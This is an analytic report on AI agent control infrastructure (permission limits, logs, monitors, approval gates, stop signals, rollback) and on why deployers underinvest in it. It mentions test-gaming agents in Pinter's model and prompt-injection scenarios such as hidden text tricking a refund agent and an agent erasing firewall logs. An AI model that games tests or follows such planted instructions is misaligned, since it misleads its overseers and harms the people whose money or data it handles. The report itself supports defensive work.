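# Correcting underinvestment in AI control infrastructure: regulatory thresholds, liability and market expectations

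## What is AI control infrastructure, and who decides whether it is built?

AI control infrastructure is the set of technical and organisational means a company uses to limit, monitor, stop and reverse what a deployed AI system does. The subject has grown with the spread of AI agents, which are systems, today usually built around a large language model, that plan and carry out a series of actions with only occasional human involvement. An agent can read messages, query databases, call other software and, where its owner allows it, spend money. Unlike a chatbot, which leaves a person to act on its answers, an agent can act on a wrong answer itself, for example by sending a payment before anyone has checked it.

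Three parties influence how such a system behaves. The developer builds and supplies the underlying model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own operations or services. The user is the person who gives the agent a task or deals with it, such as a clerk in a refunds department. The deployer makes most decisions about controls, much as it makes other spending decisions, by comparing a control's cost with the benefit it expects to receive. Many economists and lawyers argue that this comparison leads deployers to spend too little, because other people suffer much of the harm from a failure.

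In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) distinguish between making agents safer by changing the agents themselves, through training or instructions, and doing so by building systems around them. They compare this with road traffic, where training changes the driver, while traffic lights and speed cameras work regardless of who is driving. Control infrastructure consists mostly of systems around the agent, but it also includes organizational arrangements (who may press the stop button and who responds to the alarm) and a few mechanisms inside the model.

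### The parts of control infrastructure

Take a retailer whose agent answers complaints, issues refunds and pays suppliers' invoices.

Permission limits determine what the agent can do at all. A network rule that lets an agent reach the payments system doesn't limit which payments it can make, as *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out. A useful limit applies to the content of each request, for example by allowing refunds only against an existing order, only to the card that paid for it, and only up to $200. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch.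 An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that access, and can alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The agencies want systems to check authority again at every request.

Each agent also needs its own identity. Companies sometimes lend an agent an employee's login, and any refund the agent issues is then recorded as the employee's. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), recommends giving each running copy of an agent a persistent ID and a named owner who is accountable for what it does. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose making some of this information available to outsiders. Before processing a large transfer, for example, a bank could check a registry to see what the agent is authorized to do and, where necessary, on whose behalf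 it acts.

Logs record what the agent did, and monitoring means watching that activity while there is still time to intervene. For a refund, the log should include the complaint, the records the agent consulted, each call to other software and the amount, so that an investigator can reconstruct the decision. The agent must not be able to edit the log. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a malicious insider asks a maintenance agent to install a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. Monitoring would detect a pattern such as 400 refunds in an hour to newly opened accounts. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage computer clusters, uses such signs to trigger automatic responses. Each agent has limits on software calls, changes per period and spending, and a circuit breaker hands the case to a human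 after repeated failures or refusals.

In the same design, when the agent attempts a consequential action, a gateway suspends the call and shows a human approver the requester, the reason, the exact details and a preview of the effect. The approval covers only that call and then expires, so nobody can reuse approval of one customer's $900 refund to pay another customer. The agent can read live systems freely, needs approval to change them, and cannot delete anything in them at all.

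Shutting down a misbehaving agent must also stop any helper agents it has delegated work to, which may otherwise keep running. Reid and colleagues therefore call for a stop signal that passes down to every helper, plus a time limit that ends any helper the signal misses. *The CASE Framework* (2026) adds quarterly drills with recorded timings, since an untested switch may not work.

Rollback undoes actions an agent has already taken. The retailer can hold refunds for a few hours and cancel the wrong ones, but once the money has gone it needs a compensating action, such as a claim on the recipient. Some actions cannot be undone. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes beyond the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not put that customer back.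 The harm was small, but the person harmed had no say in the use of the agent. Rollback also carries a risk that Chan and colleagues identify as moral hazard. If mistakes are easy to undo and somebody else bears the burden of undoing them, people have less reason to watch the agent.

Containment limits how far a failure can spread. The retailer might run the refund agent in a separate environment from the agent that pays suppliers, without open internet access. An attacker who hijacks the refund agent can then still cost the retailer some refund money, but will find it much harder to reach anything else.

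### Who can supply which part

The European Union's AI Act similarly divides the chain into three roles: the provider of the general-purpose model, the provider of the system that incorporates the model, and the deployer (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). A software vendor or the deployer's own engineers may fill the second role.

Some controls have to come from the developer. Only the developer of a closed model can train it to resist hidden instructions in a customer's email, and only the developer can tell buyers much about its known failure modes. The developer also has to build any monitor that reads a closed model's internal activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes an answer. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a probe that needs little compute, screens the activations in all traffic and passes suspicious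 exchanges to a stronger classifier. A retailer that rents a model over the internet never sees those activations, though one that runs an open-weight model on its own machines does, and could in principle build such a probe. Building a safeguard into the model can also be more efficient. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a safeguard against reproducing sensitive training data, for example, works more reliably in the model than as a patchwork of overlapping filters downstream.

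The developer does not know the retailer's refund policy and cannot foresee risks that arise only when an agent uses particular tools in a particular business. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes the team that deploys the agent responsible for its permissions, tools and channels, and makes operators and users responsible for approval and escalation. Careful training may not be enough to make an agent safe if its deployer has given it unrestricted access to the accounts.

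A deployer doesn't have to build all of its share from scratch. *HGC* (2026) reviews the public documentation of seven agent tools and platforms and finds that many of the parts are available, including agent identities in Microsoft Agent 365; role-based access, approval gates and logs in OpenAI Workspace Agents; and exportable session records in Salesforce Agentforce. The documentation doesn't show whether any customer has turned these features on, and somebody at the retailer still has to choose the $200 limit and staff the approval queue.

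Other parts are of little use until other firms adopt them. Chan and colleagues observe that an oversight system or a rollback mechanism helps the first company that installs it, whereas an agent ID is useful only if the parties the agent deals with recognise it. A single deployer therefore has less reason to pay for IDs that outsiders can check than for a cap on its own refunds.

### What controls cost

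Engineering is the most obvious expense. A sandbox, which isolates the agent's tools from everything else, is safe but needs new configuration for each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Safeguards also delay each action and wrongly block some legitimate ones, according to *Parallax* (2026), a proposal for separating an agent's reasoning from its power to act. *Parallax* treats wrongful blocks as the most serious practical drawback because irritated users switch the safeguard off.

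Computing and storage come next. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and credit histories. Storing and processing a log of every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents becomes impractically expensive. Automated real-time checks also need extra computing, but this overhead can fall quickly. Anthropic cut its classifiers' overhead from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what the light check flags.

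Human review adds wage costs and slows work, and it can add surprisingly little safety. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose users approve 97% of its requests for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary requests. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers also had none of their own code at risk, so a clerk who approves refunds all day might do better. Among business customers, users of the automated check submit about 25% more code changes, which roughly indicates how much constant approvals slow work, although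 keen adopters may simply be more productive.

How much review is worth paying for? *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a formula. Let a be the share of the agent's actions that no human reviews, c the cost of reviewing one action, and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Unreviewed actions build on one another, so errors multiply as a rises, and β measures how strongly. The expected cost per action is

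T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first term is spending on reviewers and the second is the harm that review doesn't prevent. If h is greater than c, the cheapest policy is to review everything. If h is smaller, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (c − h)/(2βh), or everything if that exceeds 1. Suppose reviewing a refund costs $3 (c) and β is 1.25. If the expected harm (h) is $1, the retailer should leave 80% of refunds unreviewed. If it is $4, the retailer should review every refund.

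The answer depends heavily on whose harm h includes. A retailer that bears only a fifth of the $4 will enter $0.80, get a result of 1.1, and review nothing. This calculation is correct for the retailer's own accounts but badly wrong for everyone else because it omits the $3.20 of harm that they bear. Srikumar and Nguyen say that engineering budgets now determine what companies monitor more than risk does, and Chan and colleagues doubt that the market can be relied on to supply as much oversight as society would want.

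### The $2 million example

A deployer's internalised share is the fraction of the harm that it bears itself, and it varies with the kind of failure. When the refund agent pays out too much, the retailer loses its own money, so the share is close to 100%. When the agent leaks customers' bank details, the customers suffer the fraud and the lost time. The retailer bears only what courts and regulators make it pay, the business it loses when customers leave, and the cost of its own cleanup. Economists call the rest of the harm an externality, a cost that falls on people who did not make the decision.

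Suppose a full set of controls costs a deployer $2m a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50m harm from 10% to 2%. Suppose also that the deployer's internalised share is 20%, so it would bear $10m of the harm. These figures are illustrative.

| Per year | Everyone affected | The deployer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm without controls | $5m | $1m |
| Expected harm with controls | $1m | $0.2m |
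| Saving from controls | $4m | $0.8m |
| Cost of controls | $2m | $2m |
| Net result of building | $2m gain | $1.2m loss |

The controls would cost $2m and save society $4m, so they are worth building, but the deployer does not build them because they would save it only $0.8m. This is the simplest form of underinvestment, which means spending less on controls than would minimise the total cost of controls and harm to everyone. The deployer in the example knows the odds exactly and judges its own interests correctly, since building the controls would leave it $1.2m worse off.

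Three main levers can close that $1.2m gap. A legal threshold requires every firm or system that meets some trigger, such as size or type of use, to maintain a minimum level of control (a safety floor). It closes the gap if operating without the controls would cost the deployer at least $1.2m a year in expected penalties. Liability raises the internalised share, and at 50% the controls save the deployer $2m, which is enough to break even. Market expectations are what customers, insurers, lenders, investors and auditors assume a competent deployer has in place. They close the gap when having the controls is worth another $1.2m a year to the deployer in contracts won, lower premiums or cheaper capital.

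## Why would a deployer build too little?

In the $2 million example, the deployer builds nothing because four-fifths of the harm falls on other people. Four other causes can also lead a deployer to build too little. Some safeguards benefit firms that did not pay for them, some failures spread from firm to firm, buyers often cannot see which services are safe, and a cautious firm may lose business to a faster rival. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, making a firm pay more damages does little if the main problem is that customers would pay for good controls but cannot tell which firms have them.

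### Harm to outsiders

Companies have least reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026). The $2 million example treats prevention as all or nothing, but most deployers can choose how much to do. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model that choice as one of verification effort, meaning what a deployer puts into checking that its agents did what people wanted. The model uses these symbols:

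- v is one deployer's effort, and κ(v) is its cost. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.
- V is the combined effort of all deployers.
- L_a is the amount of work that agents do.
- τ, between 0 and 1, is alignment, or how closely that work matches what people intended.
- s_v is the share of the work that deployers can afford to check. It rises with V.
- ϑ is the internalised share.

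The harm that gets through is the misaligned part of the unchecked work:

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

If agents issue 100,000 refunds, 2% of them wrong, and deployers can check 70%, then 0.02 × 0.3 × 100,000 = 600 wrong refunds slip through. Let X be in money. A deployer wants to minimise κ(v) + ϑX, its own costs plus its share of the harm. One more unit of effort costs κ′(v). It raises the checked share by ∂s_v/∂V and so prevents harm worth (1 − τ)L_a · ∂s_v/∂V, of which the deployer counts only the fraction ϑ. The deployer stops where the extra cost equals the extra benefit to itself:

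κ′(v) = ϑ(1 − τ)L_a · ∂s_v/∂V

A planner who counted everyone's costs would set ϑ to 1. With any smaller ϑ the right-hand side shrinks, and the deployer stops earlier. As ϑ approaches zero, effort vanishes. (It vanishes sooner if even the first unit of effort is expensive.)

Suppose unchecked agents would cause $5m of harm a year, each unit of effort brings another 10% of the work under checks, and v units cost $50,000 × v². The numbers here and in the other worked examples below are illustrative.

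| Internalised share | Effort | Work checked | Cost of effort | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 50% | $1.25m | $2.50m | $3.75m |
| 50% | 2.5 | 25% | $0.31m | $3.75m | $4.06m |
| 20% | 1 | 10% | $0.05m | $4.50m | $4.55m |
| 0% | 0 | 0% | $0 | $5.00m | $5.00m |

Raising the internalised share from 20% to 50% removes about three-fifths of the avoidable loss. But a deployer won't buy the $2m package until the share reaches 50%. The effect of a partial increase in liability therefore depends on whether deployers can buy controls a little at a time.

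Catalini and colleagues also write the problem with a price in place of a fraction. The priced liability wedge, ℓ, is what each unit of harm actually costs the firm through courts, insurers, regulators and lost reputation. The firm picks a verification budget B, at cost C(B), to minimise C(B) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − s_v(B))L_a, which gives

C′(B) = ℓ(1 − τ)L_a · s_v′(B)

The budget rises with ℓ and with the number of working agents. It falls as alignment improves, so a developer that ships a better-behaved model gives its customers a reason to spend less on checking. A planner would also spend less in that case, so the cut alone doesn't show underinvestment. But when ℓ is near zero, the budget falls to the minimum no matter how much harm the agents do.

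A deployer that ignores outsiders' losses may also deploy too many agents. In Choi (2026), *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, a firm chooses how widely to deploy AI (α) and how much to spend on security (d). The chance of a breach is α/(α + d) and the damage is λαθ, where θ is the system's capability and λ the severity of a breach. The firm's best choice is to spend √(λθ) − 1 on security per unit of deployment and to deploy θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ) units, where μ is how ready the organisation is to use AI. For example, if θ = 4 and μ = 8, a firm that counts only its own losses (say, λ = 1) deploys 9 units and spends 9 on security. If it counted everyone's losses (say, λ = 5), it would deploy about 4 units and spend about 14. The result depends on Choi's assumption that firms give more capable systems wider access, which would be less accurate for firms with good permission limits.

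### Safeguards that other firms enjoy free

Deployers would build too little even if no outsider suffered. Catalini and colleagues point out that one firm's verification produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge that every other firm can use. A retailer might pay engineers to work out how hidden text in a complaint tricked its agent into issuing refunds. Once the fix is public, the retailer's competitors can copy it for almost nothing.

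*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) uses a game to show the effect on spending. Two firms share a system, and either firm's safeguard protects both. Suppose stopping an attack is worth $1m to each firm, and a filter that stops a fraction x of attacks costs $1m × x². A firm on its own would choose a filter that stops half. With a neighbour, its filter matters only for the attacks that the neighbour's filter misses, so each firm chooses one that stops a third. Together they stop 56% of attacks, and each gains $0.44m after paying for its filter. If each had built the filter it would choose on its own, they would have stopped 75% and each gained $0.50m. Good intentions alone would not produce that result, because a firm whose neighbour stops half of all attacks does best by cutting its own filter to a quarter.

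This is free riding, and Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds the same problem in the capacity to respond to AI emergencies. Many parties benefit from that capacity, but the burden falls on whoever slows down or pays for standby staff. Mengesha writes about AI developers, but deployers that need a shared incident team face the same problem.

In the verification-effort model, ϑ also accounts for free riding. Catalini and colleagues assume so many deployers that each is vanishingly small. Taken literally, this means that no single firm's effort would change V, so each firm would choose to make none. The equation makes sense only if ϑ is the share of the benefit that the deployer captures, whether the rest goes to victims or to competitors. If a court made firms pay for every injury, a deployer would take the victims' share into account, but not the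 share that goes to competitors.

### Failures that spread between firms

Agents increasingly take instructions from other companies' agents, so a hijacked agent at one firm can cause trouble at the next. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), of the US Federal Reserve System, analyse such networks in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Each firm i chooses a level of prevention c_i between 0 and 1, at a cost of (k/2)c_i². A compromise starts at a firm with no prevention at rate λ₀, passes along each link with strength t, and costs every firm it reaches w. Their theorem gives the gap between what is best for all the firms together and what firm i chooses for itself:

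shortfall of firm i = (wλ₀/k) × (reach of firm i)

Reach counts every path from firm i to other firms and discounts each path by t for every link in it. (If the matrix A has a 1 wherever a compromise can pass from one firm to another, reach is the sum of the off-diagonal entries in row i of (I − tA)⁻¹.)

Take three firms in a line. An invoicing service's agent sends instructions to a retailer's agent, which sends orders to a supplier's agent. Their yearly rates of compromise are

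- invoicing service: λ₀(1 − c₁)
- retailer: λ₀[(1 − c₂) + t(1 − c₁)]
- supplier: λ₀[(1 − c₃) + t(1 − c₂) + t²(1 − c₁)]

Suppose λ₀ = 0.1 a year, w = $8m, k = $2m and t = 0.5. One unit of prevention lowers a firm's own expected loss by wλ₀ = $0.8m, and the marginal cost of prevention is $2m × c, so every firm stops at c = 0.4. But the invoicing service also affects the retailer (t = 0.5) and, through the retailer, the supplier (t² = 0.25), so its reach is 0.75.

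| Firm | Reach | Prevention it chooses | Best for all three | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoicing service | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Retailer | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Supplier | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Moving to the best levels cuts the three firms' combined cost, prevention included, from $2.52m to $2.39m a year. The supplier gains $140,000 and the retailer $80,000, but the invoicing service, which must do the most extra work, loses $90,000. If the supplier's agent could also pass trouble back to the invoicing service, each firm would have some reason to care about the trouble it passes on, and would choose a level of about 0.46. But the best level for the three together would rise to 0.8, so the gap between the chosen level and the best one would widen.

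Firms underinvest here even though each pays in full for its own losses, so a rule that only made them bear those losses would change nothing. An efficient rule would also have to treat firms differently. Nagaraj and Lee want supervisors to base each firm's required prevention on its position in the network as well as its stand-alone risk. In their simulated network of 200 firms, requiring the best level of prevention everywhere cuts expected harm by 39%, before counting the cost of the extra prevention.

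The model probably exaggerates the problem because it assumes that a firm's prevention stops only compromises that start at that firm. Under that assumption, the retailer can do nothing about bad instructions from the invoicing service. In practice, it can check instructions when they arrive. The containment measures that do this protect the retailer itself, so it has more reason to build them than the theorem implies.

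Failures can also hit many firms at once without spreading from one to another, because many applications rely on a few models. Nagaraj and Lee add that a shared model becomes a more attractive target as more firms adopt it. Each adopter slightly raises the danger for the others without paying for it.

### Buyers who cannot see the controls

Sometimes the person at risk is the customer, who would pay for protection but cannot tell which seller provides it. Economists call this a market for lemons, after American slang for a bad used car. Suppose companies hire outside firms to run agents for them. A well-controlled service is worth $100,000 a year to a client and costs $80,000 to provide, while a poorly controlled one is worth $40,000 and costs $30,000. Clients who cannot tell them apart will pay only the average value. If a fifth of services are poor, the average is $88,000, and good providers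 survive. If two-fifths are poor, the average is $76,000, and good providers lose money and leave. Their exit lowers the average until only poor services remain, at $40,000. Everyone involved would have preferred the good service, which creates $20,000 a year in value above its cost, compared with $10,000 for the poor one.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested the buyers' side of this story in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*. They paid 330 people to judge skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, either alone or by handing the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, or lemons, only 15%. Some participants saw an accuracy label on every good system and a third of the lemons. In a pool with six lemons, picking a labelled system raised the chance of getting a good one from 40% to 67%. Participants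 used the label well enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons, although the benefit shrank when nine systems in ten were bad. Even people who could see exactly which systems were good handed over only about 58% of decisions, and earned about a fifth less than they could have.

The experiment suggests that even a crude label helps buyers, at least when it reliably exposes some of the bad sellers. It cannot show whether good sellers would stay in the market, because the prices were fixed and the sellers were simulated. The labels also described accuracy, which a client discovers with use, whereas a missing stop button may go unnoticed until someone needs it.

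### Pressure to deploy before rivals

Controls take time to install, and a competitor may win customers in the meantime. Most formal work on such races concerns AI developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates a developer's incentive to race into impatience, danger that falls on others, and a contest for a prize that one firm wins at another's expense. Deployers face such a contest too, and it makes delay more expensive for the firm than for society as a whole. If the retailer delays its refund agent and loses $1m of profit to a competitor, the competitor gains much of that money.

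Suppose the retailer bears 60% of the $4m of expected harm that the $2m controls in the earlier example would prevent. Building them would save it $2.4m, a net gain of $0.4m. Now suppose that a firm loses $1m of profit to its only rival if it builds controls and the rival does not.

| Retailer's net result | Rival builds | Rival does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer builds | $0.4m gain | $0.6m loss |
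| Retailer does not build | $1m gain | $0 |

The retailer is better off not building whatever the rival does, and the same is true of the rival. Neither builds, so each ends up with nothing instead of the $0.4m it would get if both built. A rule that bound both firms would cost each less than building alone, because neither would lose customers to the other.

A private agreement would be fragile, particularly where cheating is hard to see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two-sided AI races and finds that firms are more tempted to break a pact to go slowly when rivals take longer to observe their progress. A company's internal controls are at least as hard for outsiders to observe as its progress.

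*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers tentative evidence that competition makes people less careful. Pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move advanced a player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. The researchers predicted that the size of the risk and players' attitudes to risk would affect their choices, but neither effect appeared. Exploratory analysis of 338 participants then found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after a rival did, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest regression. Evidence that falling behind had the same effect was weaker and depended on how the researchers set up the regression. Because these findings are exploratory and the players were individuals risking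 only their own winnings, they are a reason to study deployers more than a measurement of how deployers behave.

### Externality or coordination failure?

The invoicing service chooses 0.4 whatever its neighbours do. Nagaraj and Lee stress this because it means a meeting of the three firms would achieve little. Each could promise to do more, but the invoicing service would still save $90,000 by returning to 0.4. This is a pure externality, and closing the gap takes a price or a rule. A charge of $0.6m for each unit of missing prevention (wλ₀ times a reach of 0.75) would lead the service to choose 0.7 by itself, or a law could require 0.7. The retailer and supplier could also pay the service to improve, since they gain $220,000 between them, but such deals become impractical among thousands of firms that barely know of one another. Damages work as a price only if the firm has enough assets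 to pay them.

A small change in the assumptions produces a different problem. Suppose each of two firms faces a 40% chance of a breach that would destroy its $10m business, and a $3.5m control would eliminate that risk. If its neighbour is unprotected, a firm also faces a 20% chance that a breach will spread from the neighbour, and the control does not prevent this. A firm hit by both breaches still loses only $10m.

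| Expected cost to a firm | Neighbour builds | Neighbour does not build |
|---|---|---|
| Firm builds | $3.5m | $5.5m |
| Firm does not build | $4.0m | $5.2m |

Protecting a business is worth less if a neighbour may ruin it anyway. Here a firm should build only if it expects its neighbour to build. The firms can therefore settle into both building, which costs each $3.5m, or neither building, which costs each $5.2m. The second outcome is a coordination failure, which Nagaraj and Lee associate with Kunreuther and Heal's 2003 work on interdependent security. Credible assurance that the other firm will build may be enough to fix it, because once both build, neither gains by stopping. An industry standard, or a few large firms going first, might provide that assurance without any penalty.

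Assurance has to be specific to work. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which contributions collapsed when players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies file what they would do in set scenarios, so that each can see what to expect of the others. That could help the two firms in the table, but it would not lead the invoicing service to build more or stop the firms with the shared filter from free riding. Those firms would need a binding agreement, a subsidy or joint funding. Fixing the market for lemons would require a signal that bad providers cannot easily copy.

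The models do not show which of these problems deployers actually have, because none has been estimated on deployment data. Nagaraj and Lee call their numbers illustrative and calibration an open problem, and Catalini and colleagues offer no estimate of ϑ or ℓ. Choi cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave agents more privileges than the agents needed and only 22% applied access controls consistently. Any of the causes above could produce those figures, and so could inexperience. A more useful test would follow what a firm does after its neighbours tighten their controls. If the firm cuts its own controls, that points to free riding. If it changes nothing, that fits the contagion model. If it builds more, that suggests a coordination problem, unless the firm has simply learned from its neighbours how to build controls.

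## How far does voluntary investment go?

Deployers also have selfish reasons to build controls, because accidents cost them money and poor controls limit what they can safely use agents for. Three models from 2026 deal with how much investment such market pressures produce.

### Competition between deployers

In the earlier example of two competing retailers, the one that built controls lost customers to the other. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, shows how competition can also work in safety's favour. One developer rents a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency pays through fines or a damaged reputation. Safety training makes such accidents rarer, and both the developer and the agency can pay for it. An agency's cost per sale is

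a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

- a is the cost with a perfectly trained model.
- b is the accident cost that training can remove.
- k is the agency's own safety training, measured in examples, and n is the developer's.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the developer's examples because they fit the agency's business less well.
- β sets how quickly accidents fall as training increases.

The agency keeps adding examples until the next one would save less than its price, λ. The total amount of training it wants is

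(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where A is the profit an agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit. Competition enters through A. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking sales from its competitors. It counts those sales as a gain, although they add nothing to the industry's total.

If five agencies offer close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 means identical) and β is 1, each agency wants about 90% more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit. It also wants 9% more than would maximise the combined gains of firms and consumers, not counting any direct harm to consumers from accidents.

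More competitors leave each firm with fewer sales, so each has less to gain from cutting its cost per sale. Adding competitors therefore doesn't necessarily make each firm safer. With ten agencies instead of two, each would want 38% less training.

The developer has a weaker incentive to train the model. Its training helps every agency at once, but it has to spend the money before it negotiates access fees, and the fees return only part of the benefit. If the developer has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription and faces a ρ of 0.5, it does a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. As long as the agencies also train the model, they make up the difference and accidents don't increase, but each agency pays separately for work that the developer could have done once.

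Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only everyday errors that become steadily rarer with training. The firms are identical, and safety means training data, not permission limits or stop buttons. The results also depend heavily on who pays for accidents. When an appendix adds harm to consumers that firms do not pay for, the case for markets weakens quickly. By its formula, if training can remove all of that harm, the five agencies invest too little once they bear less than about 82% of accident costs. At the 20% share in the $2 million example, they would do only about half the training that would be best for everyone. (A legal minimum would raise safety in this model, at some cost in profit.)

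### Controls that make wider deployment profitable

In Choi's model, a firm with weak controls deploys less AI than it would with stronger ones. The severity of a breach, λ, depends on the permission limits and containment the firm has built up over years. When the firm chooses its deployment and yearly security spending optimally, its profit is half the square of its deployment, so anything that restricts deployment cuts profit steeply.

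Choi illustrates this with four industries, using IBM's estimates of breach costs to set λ. With the system's capability (θ) and the organisation's readiness (μ) both at 2, a firm that faced no security risk would deploy 4 units. A retailer (λ = 0.71) would deploy 2.62 and a healthcare firm (λ = 2) only 1. If the healthcare firm halved λ, it would deploy 2.17 units, and its profit would rise from 0.5 to 2.36. It would therefore pay up to 1.86, nearly four times its current profit, for controls that halved λ, even if no law required them.

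Choi assumes that companies give more capable systems wider access, so better models can strengthen this incentive. If a financial firm (λ = 1.25) upgrades from a system with θ = 0.5 to one with θ = 2, its profit falls from 1.76 to 1.69. The firm does better to keep the old system until it improves its controls.

Some deployers do appear to hold back. Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 750 enterprise leaders. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations had delayed AI deployments, by almost six months on average, mainly because of concerns about data security and governance. AvePoint, which sells data-governance software, commissioned the survey. The delays suggest that weak controls hurt these companies, but not that the companies then built better ones.

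A firm that builds controls to deploy more may do more harm to outsiders. Choi assumes that a breach at the healthcare firm costs others 1.5 times what it costs the firm. Halving λ cuts the expected damage per unit of deployment by about 30%, but deployment more than doubles, so outsiders' expected losses rise from 3.0 to 4.6. The firm gains 1.86, but the net gain after counting outsiders' added losses is only 0.25. Choi leaves competitors out of the model, and notes that they might push a firm into adopting a system its controls cannot contain.

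### Prices that restrain agents

An economist at the Bank for International Settlements, Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, studies whether markets could restrain the agents themselves. Each agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and a task its owner never authorised, such as gaming the test that measures its performance. The agent's objective combines the firm's expected profit with a score from the unauthorised task. It diverts capacity up to the point where

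m × (extra profit from a unit of useful work) = extra score from a unit of diversion

where m is the share of profit that the owner can expect to keep after a possible economy-wide loss.

Falling wages partly limit diversion. When agents everywhere divert capacity, employees have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, so an agent that diverts another unit gives up more profit.

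Shared risk weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that diversion raises the chance of a loss that destroys part of everyone's income but leaves the agents' scores untouched. If the loss would destroy half of all income and its probability rose from 2% to 20%, m would fall from 0.99 to 0.90. Useful work would then count for less in each agent's objective, so agents would divert more, raising the risk again. The same economy can therefore settle into either low or high diversion.

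In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, which reduces an agent's incentive to divert. If every firm verifies more, wages rise and useful AI becomes less profitable, which partly offsets the improvement, so more verification alone may not leave people better off. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can make them better off, because it reduces diversion and the shared risk without reducing useful output. A single firm has too little incentive to make that shift because it treats wages and the shared risk as beyond its control.

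The price mechanism works only if the agent's objective includes profit. It also does not reward a deployer for building a stop button. Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible parameter values instead of estimating them from companies' behaviour. The models' central values imply little diversion for now, but their adverse scenarios allow much greater losses.

### Which controls companies will probably build unaided

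These models treat safety or verification as a single quantity, but the incentive to invest varies by control. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Alan Chan expects private companies to build most of the tools that help users control their own agents. These include limited and revocable permissions, previews of an agent's actions, undo functions, and monitors that flag misread instructions. People are more likely to use agents they can control, so these features help sell the product.

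Chan also expects companies to build what agents need to deal with websites and each other, such as identification, reputation systems and shared protocols. Online retailers, for example, want to block spam but admit agents that come to buy. Governments may need to help in a few areas, for example by letting businesses verify official IDs.

Companies have less incentive to invest in systems that protect the economy as a whole. If several businesses use one company's agent to manage their stock, a single malicious instruction on a supplier's website could hijack all of them. Pooling monitoring data could reveal the pattern, and an emergency circuit breaker could suspend the agents. But customers rarely choose an agent for its effect on economic stability, and competitors may be reluctant to share information. In finance, similar safeguards came only after crises. The United States created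 its Financial Stability Oversight Council after the 2008 crisis, and the Securities and Exchange Commission standardised trading circuit breakers after the 1987 crash.

Even controls that sell may have poor settings. Chan's examples are default spending limits that are too high and undo functions that companies hide for certain actions. Chan still thinks governments should mostly monitor the situation for now. Private companies championed encrypted web connections, for example, and they tend to improve their security when high-profile failures increase demand for it.

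Chan's prediction is most convincing where the buyer of a control is also the potential victim, as when the retailer caps its own refunds.

### What deployers report

Much of the survey evidence on deployers comes from companies that sell help with AI governance. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, reports its own poll of technology companies in *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026). EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) covers two more EY polls, one run with Oxford Economics. Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey by the research company Vanson Bourne and quotes the chief executive of Avanade, a technology consultancy.

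| Survey | Respondents | Main results |
|---|---|---|
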